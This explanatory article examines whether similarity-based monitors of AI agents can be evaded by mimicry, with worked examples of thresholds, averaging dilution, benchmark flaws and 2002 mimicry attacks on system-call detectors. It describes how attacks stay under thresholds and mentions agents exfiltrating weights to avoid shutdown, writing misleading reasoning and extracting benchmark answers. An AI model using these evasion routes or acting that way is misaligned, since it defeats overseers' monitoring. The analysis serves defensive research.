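# Can semantic-similarity monitors of AI agents be evaded by mimicking normal behavior?

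## What does a semantic-similarity monitor compare?

A semantic-similarity monitor converts a record of an AI agent's behavior into vectors and measures how close they are to a reference. The reference can be the agent's past normal behavior, the task a user assigned, or a set of known attacks. The monitor raises an alarm when the measurement crosses a set limit. This approach is appealing because nobody has to list in advance every harmful thing an agent might do.

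Since the 1980s, security researchers have built anomaly detectors, which learn the normal behavior of a computer or network and flag departures from it. Attackers responded with mimicry attacks, which reach their goal while staying within the behavior the detector accepts. Whether monitors of AI agents share this weakness depends first on what they measure.

### What goes into the record

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as file access, email or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for logging what agents do, gives the example of a model that looks up a customer's purchase history before recommending a product. Each action is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name, the arguments the agent passes and the response. In an example from the Model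 Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, the agent calls a weather tool with the argument "New York", and the response is 72°F and partly cloudy. A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's steps on one task.

Monitors vary in how much of an agent's trajectory they receive, and a score cannot reflect anything missing from the log. OpenTelemetry's conventions include the agent's name in the ordinary record but make the message history and system instructions opt-in. The detector in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) uses tool names, arguments and responses but none of the agent's reasoning. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) instead describes a design for financial institutions in which the monitor analyzes the reasoning the agent writes before it acts. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that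 written reasoning is not always a faithful account of how a model reached its output, so they treat a shift in it as grounds for review, not as proof.

### From a logged step to an alarm

Once a step is in the log, an encoder (a neural network) converts its text into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of similar texts. Red Hat's 2025 introduction to Cordon, a tool that searches log files for odd entries, gives the example of "Connection timeout after 30 seconds" and "Request timed out: no response". These messages share almost no words, but their embeddings are close together, and the embedding of an out-of-memory error is far from both. Zavrak's detector produces 384 numbers for the arguments of each call and another 384 for the response, then joins the two lists.

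Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) point out in *Hodoscope* that when a monitor embeds the raw text of actions, they can cluster by software project instead of by what the agent was doing. Their tool therefore has a language model summarize each tool call in general terms and embeds the summary, so that searches for a function definition in two different projects end up near each other.

The usual way to compare two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity:

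cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it removes the effect of length and leaves only direction. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0 and opposite vectors score −1, though pairs of text embeddings mostly score between 0 and 1. Many monitors instead use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so a higher number means a more unusual action.

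Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose normal behavior points in the direction (1, 0) and the operator sets the threshold at 0.8. An action at (0.96, 0.28) has length 1, because 0.96² + 0.28² = 1, so its similarity to (1, 0) is 0.96 and it passes. An action at (0.6, 0.8) also has length 1, but its similarity is 0.6, so the monitor flags it. The normal region, meaning all behavior the monitor accepts without an alarm, is the wedge within about 37 degrees of (1, 0).

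A similarity threshold such as 0.8 is sometimes just a default. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, inspected software components that embed two texts and compare their cosine similarity with a constant. In nine of them, the constants ranged from 0.30 to 0.95. Narayanan and Nagaraj start from a target false-alarm rate. They repeatedly sample certified normal runs to measure the distances that arise by chance, then set the threshold for the most critical agents so that about 5 percent of normal monitoring periods would exceed it. When they drew samples of the wrong size, normal agents in the top risk class exceeded the threshold roughly 90 percent of the time, even in a simulation with synthetic vectors, which lacks the unexpected variation of production data. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, instead chose the threshold that best balanced detections against false alarms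 on a validation set with known anomalies.

The consequences of an alarm depend on the monitor. Narayanan and Nagaraj's design sends a sample of the agent's reasoning to a human reviewer when the distance is slightly above the threshold, and takes the agent offline when the distance exceeds 1.5 times the threshold. Zavrak's detector scores a session only after the last tool call, so its alarms can help an investigator but come too late to stop the agent's actions in that session.

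### Distance to what, exactly?

The example used a single direction to represent all normal behavior. A working agent has thousands of past actions, so a monitor needs a rule for measuring a new action's distance from all of them together.

The simplest rule is to average the vectors for normal behavior and measure how far new behavior is from that center. Narayanan and Nagaraj average at least 500 certified runs for an agent in the top risk class and compare that center with the average of the latest 100 runs. This works if normal behavior forms one cluster. But if an agent has two routine jobs, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the center points toward (0.71, 0.71). Each job then has a similarity of 0.71 to the center and sets off an alarm at a threshold of 0.8. An action halfway between the two jobs scores 1, even though it closely resembles neither.

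Nearest-neighbor distance avoids this problem. Cordon finds the k stored items closest to a new item x (five by default) and averages the distances:

S(x) = (1/k) × Σ distance(x, neighbor i), for i = 1 to k

Once the monitor has many past examples of each job, the two routine jobs score close to 0 and the halfway action scores about 0.29. However, the monitor also treats anything repeated often as normal. Red Hat warns that a critical error that appears 500 times in a log will score as normal because it sits in a dense cluster of copies of itself.

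Another method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on normal examples rebuilds normal inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the method uses the size of the error, called the reconstruction error, as the score. If the network had learned that normal vectors lie along the first axis, it would rebuild (0.96, 0.28) as (0.96, 0), a squared error of 0.08, and (0.6, 0.8) as (0.6, 0), a squared error of 0.64.

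A monitor can score individual steps or whole trajectories. Advani first averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a trajectory and found that this diluted the unusual ones. In the two-dimensional example, nine steps at (1, 0) and one at (0.6, 0.8) average to (0.96, 0.08), whose similarity to (1, 0) is 0.997, although the tenth step alone would have raised an alarm. Advani's final model takes in the steps in order and tries to rebuild the sequence, so it can detect a step that is out of place.

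### Normal, on task, or like a known attack

Each of these scores can be used for three different comparisons, and an attack that evades one may be caught by another.

A classic anomaly detector compares new behavior with past normal behavior. Narayanan and Nagaraj's monitor works this way, and Hodoscope loosely does too. Hodoscope compares groups of trajectories (for instance, one model against others on the same test) and shows a human reviewer which kinds of action are unusually common in one group. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) applies the same idea to single prompts. It measures the cosine distance between a clean prompt and a version with an injected instruction, and treats a large distance as a sign of tampering.

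A monitor that compares an agent's behavior with its assigned task doesn't need a history of normal runs. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (2026) defines semantic drift as 1 − cos(xₜ, x₀), where x₀ represents the task at the start and xₜ represents the system's reasoning at step t. The paper uses this number to evaluate runs, not to control them. Advani's model uses both the task and normal plans as references. One half learns to place a task and a suitable plan close together, and the other half computes the reconstruction error against normal plans.

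Such a distance is meant to indicate whether an action is aligned with the task, but alignment involves more than similarity. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) counts an action as aligned only if it serves the user's instruction and not somebody else's, has no unauthorized or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. Resemblance to the task's wording is relevant mostly to the third condition and is weak evidence about consequences.

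Monitors that compare inputs with known attacks treat high similarity, rather than low, as suspicious. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes storing embeddings of known adversarial prompts in a database and flagging a new prompt if its similarity to any of them exceeds a threshold. In *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025), a model reduces the user's query to its essence before the search for a match, and a separate classifier checks queries that have no match. An embedding model can also be one of several layers. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of defenses for tool-using agents, describes a design in which pattern matching blocks obvious threats, a fine-tuned embedding model looks for subtler ones such as malicious tools, and a language model decides uncertain cases.

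Comparing an agent's behavior with each of the three references can give different results even when no attacker is involved. An agent starting a new, legitimate assignment is on task but behaves differently from its past. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security agent whose job includes analyzing malicious prompts, so it handles text that looks exactly like an attack. Conversely, the paper notes that an action can stay within the agent's permissions, match no attack pattern and still violate the purpose for which an organization deployed the agent.

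### Resemblance and harm

A semantic-similarity monitor catches harmful actions only to the extent that they look unusual, because its scores don't depend on what the actions do. In the worked example, (0.96, 0.28) could be an email that sends a customer list to a stranger, worded like the agent's usual weekly mailings, and (0.6, 0.8) could be a harmless currency conversion that the agent has never done before. The scores would still be 0.96 and 0.6, so the monitor would pass the leak and flag the conversion.

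Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope on the observation that misbehavior tends to be distinctive. They used it to discover that agents on one coding benchmark were recovering the answers from the project's version history. But they say that many distinctive patterns are legitimate differences in strategy, so a person decides whether a pattern is misbehavior.

Frias provides the most direct evidence that the score can fail to track meaning. The audit tested a production drift guard that was meant to check that a rewritten instruction kept its original meaning, and to fire when similarity fell below 0.60. One test pair changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients who report chest tightness, and it scored 0.9608. The guard fired on none of the 56 rewrites that broke an instruction's meaning, and none scored below 0.832. The score largely followed the wording,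 and reversing an instruction usually changes only a word or two, whereas a faithful paraphrase replaces most of the words.

Embeddings do appear to capture some meaning. When Frias held the overlap in wording constant, the best two of nine encoder configurations ranked a paraphrase above a reversal in 79 to 90 percent of comparisons. But the best cutoff shifted with the amount of overlap, so no single threshold worked at every level. The study is small, with ten pairs per condition, one annotator and one deployed system, and it tested short instructions rather than agents' tool calls. Zavrak reports a similar effect in tool calls, however. Swapping a single argument, such as one file path for another, moves the embedding only a little and may leave it within normal variation, even though the call then acts on a different file.

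### How researchers score a monitor

A handful of measures recur in the literature on detectors.

- A false alarm is an alarm on harmless behavior, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags.
- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the monitor flags.
- Precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be attacks.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are.
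- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common attacks are. On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless trajectories, a monitor with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 5 percent raises 900 correct alarms and 50 false ones, for a precision of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.92. If only 20 of 1,000 trajectories are attacks, the same monitor raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, and its precision falls to 0.27 and its F1 to 0.41. AUROC does not change with the proportion of attacks, but it summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, while an operator has to pick one.

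A more important limit here is that recall measures only how many of the test set's attacks the monitor catches. If those attacks were not designed to look normal, high recall does not indicate whether the monitor would catch attacks that were.

### Who might try to get past it

How hard it is to mimic normal behavior depends on the attacker. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, assume that an attacker can influence an agent's inputs, reasoning and actions but cannot delete or alter recorded events. Similarity monitoring depends on the same assumption, because an attacker who can edit the log doesn't need to imitate normal behavior. Under this assumption, four kinds of adversary differ in what they control and what they can find out.

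An outsider controls only text that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a file in a public repository. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an instruction planted in such text can steer an agent into a harmful sequence of tool calls that are each ordinary on their own. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to tool-using agents, describes a case from early 2025 in which attackers put malicious files into public GitHub repositories. A developer's assistant read one of the files and then sent out data from private repositories. The outsider does not write the tool calls directly and normally has no access to the log, the examples of normal behavior or the threshold. Parts of the monitor may still be public, since Zavrak's detector, Advani's model and Cordon all start from the same freely available encoder.

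A compromised tool gives an attacker more options, because the tool's output is part of the trajectory. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes tools whose written descriptions contain hidden instructions for the model, and malicious tools that register under the name of a legitimate one. A compromised tool can also return false results. In Zavrak's example, the tool changes the result of a safety check from "true" to "false". Whoever runs the tool receives the agent's real requests, so they can learn what normal calls to that tool look like, but not what the agent does elsewhere.

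A malicious user undermines any comparison with the assigned task, because the user sets that task and a harmful action can fit a harmful request perfectly. Copty and colleagues distinguish malicious users, who have an explicit attack objective, from abusive ones, who deliberately repurpose an agent without trying to compromise security (free use of a company's assistant for private work would be a mild case). To avoid relying on the user's request, they compare behavior with a profile of the agent's purpose, which they derive from the organization's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration. Users can see which requests succeed and try again, and an employee may also know the monitoring policy.

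The last adversary is the model itself. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) uses "task drift" for an agent that changes its objective without authorization, such as one that is given papers to read and starts sending emails. It uses "agentic misalignment" when the agent generated the new objective itself, as when a coding agent copies its own weights to an external server to avoid shutdown. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes this as an agent treating its own reasoning as a command, although nobody gave it the right to set its goals. Such a model chooses the order and wording of every call, which is nearly everything the monitor embeds. If the monitor also uses written reasoning, the model writes that too, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may deliberately record misleading reasoning. The model may know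 of the monitor from its instructions, from files it can open, or from published research in its training data, without knowing the particular threshold.

Any of these becomes an adaptive attacker by learning about the detector and changing behavior in response. Narayanan and Nagaraj list adaptive attacks among their open problems. They write that an adversary who knew the center of their normal cluster could keep the distance from it under the threshold while manipulating the agent into causing harm. The only defense they propose is testing for such attacks before deployment.

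## How well do these monitors catch attacks that do not hide?

Monitors catch most anomalies that are not disguised as normal behavior. In four studies published between October 2025 and May 2026, the best detectors caught 82 to 97 percent of the anomalies in the main test sets. Those figures depend heavily on how the researchers built the test sets, and none of the four studies describes an attacker who adapted to the detector.

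### A model that reads the steps in order

Trajectory Guard, which Advani published in January 2026, checks an agent's plan in about 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor. It has two parts that are trained together. One converts the task's embedding into 128 numbers. The other updates a 128-number summary at each step of the plan, then tries to rebuild the sequence of steps from that summary.

Training minimizes the sum of two errors:

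L = L(contrastive) + 0.5 × L(reconstruction)

The contrastive error compares a task's distance to its own plan, d₁, with its distance to a plan for some other task, d₂, and equals max(0, d₁ − d₂ + 1). It is zero when the wrong plan is at least 1 unit farther away than the right one. This error is meant to catch sensible plans for the wrong task, while the reconstruction error is meant to catch plans whose steps don't belong together.

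The training data were 5,752 normal trajectories from two public collections, one of customer requests in fields such as banking and telecoms and one of harmless tool calls. To create test anomalies, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three bad steps into normal trajectories that were not in the training data. The steps were meant to be plausible in form but inconsistent with the rest of the sequence. In one example, a plan for changing a family's phone services also includes a search for new applications to download.

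On 836 altered and 1,000 unaltered trajectories, Trajectory Guard reached an F1 of 0.92 (0.88 on the customer requests and 0.94 on the tool calls). Advani also tested three standard unsupervised detectors, which learn from normal data alone, on the average of each trajectory's step embeddings. A variational autoencoder, a relative of the autoencoder described earlier, scored 0.69. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, scored 0.55, and an isolation forest, which flags points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest, scored 0.53.

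These three scores are even weaker than they look. A monitor that flagged every trajectory in this test would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 836/1,836, or 0.46, for an F1 of 0.63. Two of the three detectors scored lower. The support vector machine's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 71 percent of the altered trajectories and 73 percent of the normal ones, so it could not tell them apart. The variational autoencoder could to some extent, since it flagged only about 8 percent of normal trajectories, but it missed 43 percent of the altered ones. By the same calculation, Trajectory Guard flagged about 5 percent of normal trajectories and missed 9 percent of the altered ones.

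Advani then tested the model on two outside collections: the 3,802 attacks in *RAS-Eval*, a security benchmark by Fu, Yuan and Wang (2025), and 184 logs of failures in multi-agent systems. Recall was 0.86 on the attacks and 0.92 on the failures. Neither test included normal trajectories, so the results don't measure false alarms, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 1.00 on both. The model had also trained on other collections, so it might flag a RAS-Eval trajectory because the format is unfamiliar, whether or not it contains an attack. Testing the model on normal runs from the same benchmark would show whether this happens, and Zavrak later extracted 605 such runs.

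No attacker in these tests adapted to Trajectory Guard. GPT-5 was told to write steps that don't fit, which is nearly the opposite of mimicry, and both outside collections are older than the detector. *DriftNet* (2026), which describes a later detector of planted instructions, classes the anomalies Trajectory Guard detects as non-adversarial. Advani also acknowledges that testing on anomalies written by GPT-5 risks circularity.

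### How an average hides a step

Advani blames the failure of the three standard detectors on the dilution described earlier. It can hide even a step that has nothing in common with the others: nine steps at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1) average to (0.9, 0.1), whose similarity to (1, 0) is 0.99. In general, if one step out of n is at right angles to the rest, the similarity of the average to normal is

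(n − 1) / √((n − 1)² + 1)

This gives a similarity of 0.71 for two steps, 0.89 for three, 0.97 for five and 0.99 for ten. With a threshold of 0.8, the monitor would raise an alarm only for the two-step trajectory. Scoring the odd step alone would raise an alarm in a trajectory of any length, because that step has a similarity of 0.

But averaging is probably only part of the explanation. When Advani trained Trajectory Guard with the reconstruction error alone, it still read the steps in order, and its F1 on a balanced validation set was 0.75. Flagging everything would score 0.67. F1 was 0.82 with the contrastive error alone and 0.92 with both errors. Reading the steps in order therefore helped, but comparing the plan with its task seems to have helped at least as much.

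Trajectory Guard also has a milder form of the same problem, because it compresses every trajectory into 128 numbers regardless of length. Its F1 fell from 0.96 on trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with 11 or more. The main problem was false alarms, because the model reconstructed long but valid sequences poorly.

A monitor should score each step separately. Hodoscope, the review tool by Zhong and colleagues, works on single actions, which let it expose a group of 79 suspicious actions among one model's 4,006. These were only 2 percent of the total, so they would barely have changed an average over all the actions. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) also scores individual steps, in this case to find the cause of a failed run. It learns from successful runs, computes a reconstruction error for each step of the failed one, and sets the cutoff so that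 only a chosen share of normal steps would exceed it.

There is good reason to score steps separately, but an operator who wants one verdict per trajectory still has to combine the scores, and there is no agreed way to do that. Taking the highest score keeps normal steps from diluting a suspicious one, but a single badly scored step can then get a normal run flagged, and a longer run has more chances to contain one. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) compares the mean, the maximum and the 95th percentile for detecting attacks that rely on tools already present in a system. It chooses the 95th percentile because these attacks tend to depart from normal in a few critical steps and the percentile is less sensitive than the maximum to one bad estimate. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, scored each run by its most unusual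 step and found that some other rule did better on most of their datasets.

### What labeled attacks add

The best detectors in Zavrak's May 2026 study worked on pooled embeddings (one vector for the whole session), but they were supervised, meaning they trained on labeled examples of both normal and attacked sessions. This difference explains the apparent contradiction with the findings above.

The main dataset was RAS-Eval, with 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. Zavrak first represented each session as a graph whose nodes were tool calls, linking calls that followed each other or passed data along. Using only metadata for each call (the tool's name, a number computed from the arguments, and the length of the response), a graph neural network reached an AUROC of 0.640. Embeddings of the arguments and responses raised this to 0.917, because the attacks in RAS-Eval mostly change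 the content of arguments and responses rather than which tools the agent calls.

The graph itself contributed little. Three kinds of graph network scored between 0.891 and 0.917, and a plain network without any links scored 0.896. Tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees, did better than any of these on pooled embeddings. The best ensemble had an AUROC of 0.975, and it caught 93 percent of attacks while flagging 7 percent of normal sessions. Its F1 of 0.958 is less informative, because 86 percent of the sessions are attacks and flagging every session would already give an F1 of about 0.93.

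Zavrak's detector succeeds partly because its pooling keeps more than an average. For each of the 768 numbers in the embeddings, it records both the mean and the maximum over all calls. In the ten-step example, the mean is (0.9, 0.1), close to the normal (1, 0), but the maximum is (1, 1), so the odd step shows clearly in the second number. The maximum doesn't shrink as the trajectory gets longer, but it misses a step that is unusual for having a low value.

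Labeled examples also help monitors detect attacks. For example, one number in the pooled vector might vary between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on the subject of the task, while another stays near 0 in normal sessions and rises to 0.1 in attacked ones. A detector that measures overall distance from normal will miss the small shift because the harmless variation is much larger. A classifier trained on labeled examples can learn to ignore the first number and flag sessions where the second exceeds 0.05. Zavrak's results on RAS-Eval support this. Training a network on normal sessions before labeled ones gave no advantage over starting directly with the labels. The direct approach had an AUROC of 0.800 with 10 percent of the labels and 0.944 with all of them.

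The attacks in RAS-Eval are also hard to dilute by averaging over a session. Fu and colleagues wrote two pieces of attack content for each of 29 tools and combined them in every possible way across the tools that a task uses. If all combinations are equally common, about three quarters of the tools in an attacked session carry some manipulation. Attack text in most calls should shift a session's average much more than one odd step in ten would.

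A supervised classifier needs examples of attacks in advance, and if it has learned to tell normal sessions from one set of attacks, it may not recognize a different set.

### What else a classifier can learn from the test set

A classifier will use any pattern that separates the two labels, including accidental ones created by how the researchers assembled the data. Zavrak found a large effect of this kind by comparing two ways of splitting RAS-Eval sessions into training and test sets. A random split puts sessions from the same task in both sets, while a task-disjoint split keeps each task in one set, so the detector is tested only on tasks that were not in its training data.

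| Features | Random split (AUROC) | Task-disjoint split (AUROC) | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 26 points |
| Embeddings of content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 10 points |

With a random split, a classifier that sees only metadata appears to detect attacks well. Most of that performance comes from remembering which label was common for each task, which doesn't require learning anything about attacks. Different tasks use different tools, so the tool names reveal the task, and on this benchmark the task largely predicts the label. Fu and colleagues' method for multiplying attacks produces up to 2²ⁿ − 1 of them for a task with n tools, which is 3 for one tool and 255 for four. Zavrak's data has at most eight normal sessions per task, one per language model. A session is therefore probably normal if its task has one tool and almost certainly an attack if its task has four.

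All of the AUROC figures for RAS-Eval in the discussion of labels come from task-disjoint tests, so they avoid this flaw. But the same planted text can still appear in both training and test, attached to different tasks. This is because the 3,802 attacks in RAS-Eval come from just 58 templates, and all tasks that use a given tool draw on the same two templates. Measuring how well the detector handles unfamiliar attacks would require holding out whole templates.

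The language models behind the sessions are another possible confound. Eight models produced the normal sessions, but Fu and colleagues ran the attacks on only one of them, GLM4-Flash. A detector could do well just by recognizing that model's style. If each of the eight models contributed an equal share of the normal sessions, a perfect detector of GLM4-Flash would flag every attack and one eighth of the normal sessions. It would reach an AUROC of 7/8 + 1/16, or 0.94, without using any sign of an attack.

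Zavrak acknowledges the problem and checks for it in the metadata. A classifier used to pick out GLM4-Flash's normal sessions from their metadata had an AUROC of 0.41, worse than guessing, so the metadata doesn't reveal which model ran a session. Zavrak doesn't report the same check for the embeddings, which the successful detectors use. Testing on GLM4-Flash sessions alone would remove the confound, but the benchmark has too few normal sessions from that model.

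Work on a different problem shows that the concern is realistic. Naagarajan and Streif tried to detect failed runs by agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. They measured the distance between the embedding of an agent's messages and the average of trusted runs, using the same encoder as Zavrak and Advani. This distance had an AUROC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer, but the AUROC fell to 0.547, close to guessing, when a different model did. In their largest test, the distance scored 0.551, while counting the steps in a run scored 0.716. They recommend reporting how much a detector improves on a simple measure such as run length.

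Even so, recognizing GLM4-Flash cannot fully explain Zavrak's results. In one run of a graph network, recall was 0.869 for attacks that changed both arguments and responses, 0.818 for those that changed only responses, and 0.368 for those that changed only arguments. GLM4-Flash was the target in all three groups, so a network that detected only its style should have flagged them at similar rates. The network must have been responding in part to the manipulation itself. The recall for argument-only attacks comes from just 57 sessions, of which the network caught 21, but it suggests that attacks can escape detection simply by changing little.

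Results on a second dataset, ATBench, support the same conclusion. ATBench has 1,000 curated trajectories, about half of them unsafe, that use more than 2,000 tools. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.784, catching 61 percent of the unsafe sessions and flagging 21 percent of the safe ones. Zavrak attributes the drop to shorter sessions and subtler attacks. For an operator who expects attacks unlike those in the training data, 0.784 is probably a better guide than 0.975. Both figures measure detection of fixed attacks. The attacks in RAS-Eval were public almost a year before Zavrak's detector, and nobody revised them in response to its scores.

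### Judging order and meaning with a language model

The monitors in the other two studies use language models instead of distances between embeddings. They are useful for comparison because they are also meant to recognize departures from normal trajectories.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small, 4-billion-parameter language model to read a trajectory, including the agent's written reasoning, and identify the first step that went wrong. They built 63,484 trajectories, half of them normal. For each of the others, they altered one step of a normal trajectory and had a language model continue as if the error had happened. The errors fall into three groups: mistakes that make the task fail, wasted steps, and carrying on when the task is impossible or already finished.

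The trained model had a recall of 82.5 percent and a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous trajectories) of 81.8 percent. Without the extra training, it scored 70.4 percent. The trained model identified the right step and gave a roughly matching description of the error in 53.8 percent of cases, compared with 5.5 percent before training. Once the step is identified, an agent can go back to just before the error instead of restarting the task.

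The main test used new trajectories from the same 13 tasks as the training data, so the model could have benefited from the kind of memorization that Zavrak found. A stricter test excluded tasks in simulated physical environments from the training data. On those tasks, macro-F1 was 83.1 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for a model trained on such tasks, but the share of errors correctly located fell from 52.5 to 38.3 percent. The ability to detect these errors therefore seems to transfer to new kinds of task. However, the errors are an agent's own mistakes, and the study involves no attacker.

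*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the security problem. Its detector uses logs of normal tool calls to work out which tools come before which others, then splits each log into short units. In a clinic's triage agent, for example, one unit looks up symptom keywords, gets a recommended department and fetches that department's checklist. A language model summarizes the conditions under which each unit normally occurs, such as knee or arm pain for a referral to orthopedics. For a new trajectory, TraceAegis first checks whether the trajectory's units have appeared in that order before. If they have, the language model judges whether the conditions fit.

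The researchers tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that handles purchase requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal trajectories for each. Half of the abnormal trajectories followed a sequence of calls that never occurred in normal use, and the other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as a referral to psychiatry for back pain. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis reached an F1 of 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing. Without TraceAegis, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.850 and 0.842.

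Most of the benefit came from splitting the logs into units. F1 for DeepSeek-V3 fell to 0.756 without that step, because the conditions for several different activities were merged into one unclear rule, but only to 0.908 without the conditions. Trajectory length could also explain some of the performance. Normal clinic trajectories averaged 4.7 calls, compared with 3.4 for those with an unfamiliar sequence and 6.6 for those with the wrong content, so a comparison with a count of calls would be worthwhile here too.

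For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 trajectories with an unfamiliar sequence, using any of five language models. It caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 with a familiar sequence, depending on the model. This gap did not appear for the clinic agent, where TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 caught 141 of the unfamiliar sequences and 148 of the familiar ones. A familiar sequence therefore protects an attack less when the rules for content are precise enough to expose it.

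Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, where an internal red team (staff who attack their own organization's systems to test them) targeted an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. The team created 140 anomalies in the agent's action sequence, and TraceAegis caught 132, or 94 percent. The paper calls this figure accuracy, but it is recall, and the paper gives no matching false-alarm rate. This is the most realistic test in the four studies because people deliberately attacked a production system. However, the team aimed to produce deviations that TraceAegis should notice, and the paper doesn't describe them studying its rules or changing their attacks after being caught.

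## How did mimicry defeat detectors of system-call sequences?

In 2002, two groups of researchers examined a detector closely and reshaped attacks to fit what it accepts, which no attacker in these four studies did. They targeted a family of anomaly detectors that Stephanie Forrest and colleagues at the University of New Mexico had been developing since the 1990s. These detectors record system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. Both groups found ways to evade them, although one group never ran its attack on a live machine.

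### What stide and pH record

Forrest's group took as its model the immune system, which reacts to what is foreign to the body. The group wanted a computer to react in the same way to behavior that is foreign to a program. Its best-known detector is stide, short for "sequence time-delay embedding". Stide relies on exact matches and has no measure of meaning. Despite its name, it does not produce embeddings of the kind described earlier.

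During training, the detector stide, as described in *Why 6?* (Tan and Maxion, 2002), slides a window of fixed length, such as six system calls, along the record of a program's normal runs and stores each distinct sequence. During monitoring, it slides the same window along a new record and scores each sequence 0 if it matches a stored one and 1 if it doesn't, even if only a single call differs. Stide then judges how abnormal the program's behavior is by counting the mismatches among recent sequences, for instance the last 20.

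This test tends to catch undisguised attacks. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, give the example of a mail program that an attacker has taken over. If the program adds a secret account to the password file and then opens a command shell to the network, it makes a sequence of calls that a mail program would hardly ever make, and several windows fail to match.

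A later detector, pH (for "process homeostasis"), responds to mismatches as well as detecting them. It delays each system call by 2ᵐ time units, where m is the number of mismatches in the last 128 calls. Ten mismatches make the delay 1,024 times as long as none, and 30 make it about a billion times as long, so an attack that causes many mismatches effectively stalls.

To save space, pH stores pairs of calls instead of whole sequences. Each pair records the current call, one earlier call and the distance between them. As a result, pH also accepts some sequences that never occurred in normal use. For example, if each letter stands for a system call and normal use includes ghk and mnk, pH also accepts gnk and mhk, because each earlier call in them has appeared at the same distance before k. Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, measured this effect on data from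 a server that translates internet names into addresses. With a window of six calls, the training data contained 958 distinct sequences, while the pairs from the same data allowed 9.4 million.

### What a short window lets through

Suppose a program's normal run consists of eight calls:

a b c d e b c f

With a window of three, stide stores six sequences: abc, bcd, cde, deb, ebc and bcf. It accepts any record made up entirely of these.

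Suppose an attack needs the program to make two calls, a and later f. If f comes immediately after a, stide registers a mismatch, because f only followed c in training. But the sequence abcf passes because its two windows, abc and bcf, are both in the database, although the program never made those four calls in that order. If the program's own code could never produce that order, researchers call it an "impossible path".

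A window of four catches abcf, because the sequence then fills a whole window and is not in the database. The attacker can still repeat the normal run from start to finish. That run contains a and later f, so the attack works as long as the six other calls don't interfere with it, and no window length will flag it. Inoue and Somayaji wrote in their 2007 comparison that, for real programs, longer windows make impossible paths harder to use, but neither stide nor pH can detect an attack that imitates a complete normal run.

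### Why six calls?

In 1998, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji reported that detecting every intrusion in their data required a window of at least six system calls. They had found this number by trial and error, and nobody knew why it worked or whether it would work elsewhere. Another team had found that a window of two worked just as well on its own data.

Tan and Maxion explained the number with the minimal foreign sequence, their term for a sequence that never occurs in the training data even though every shorter sequence inside it does. In the toy example, abcf is a minimal foreign sequence of length four.

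They first tested the idea on artificial data. They generated a training record of one million elements from an alphabet of eight symbols, 98 percent of which repeated the same eight-symbol cycle. They then planted one minimal foreign sequence, between two and nine symbols long, in an otherwise ordinary test record, and ran stide with every window length from 2 to 15. Stide detected the sequence in 84 of the 112 combinations of sequence length and window length, and missed it in the 28 where the window was shorter than the sequence. Counting mismatches over a longer stretch would not have helped in those 28 cases, because stide found no mismatches in them.

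For comparison, Tan and Maxion ran a detector that estimates how probable each event is given the events before it. It found the planted sequences at every window length. However, they had built those sequences from rare pieces, which a probability-based detector can pick up and stide can't. A sequence built from common pieces would give such a detector less evidence.

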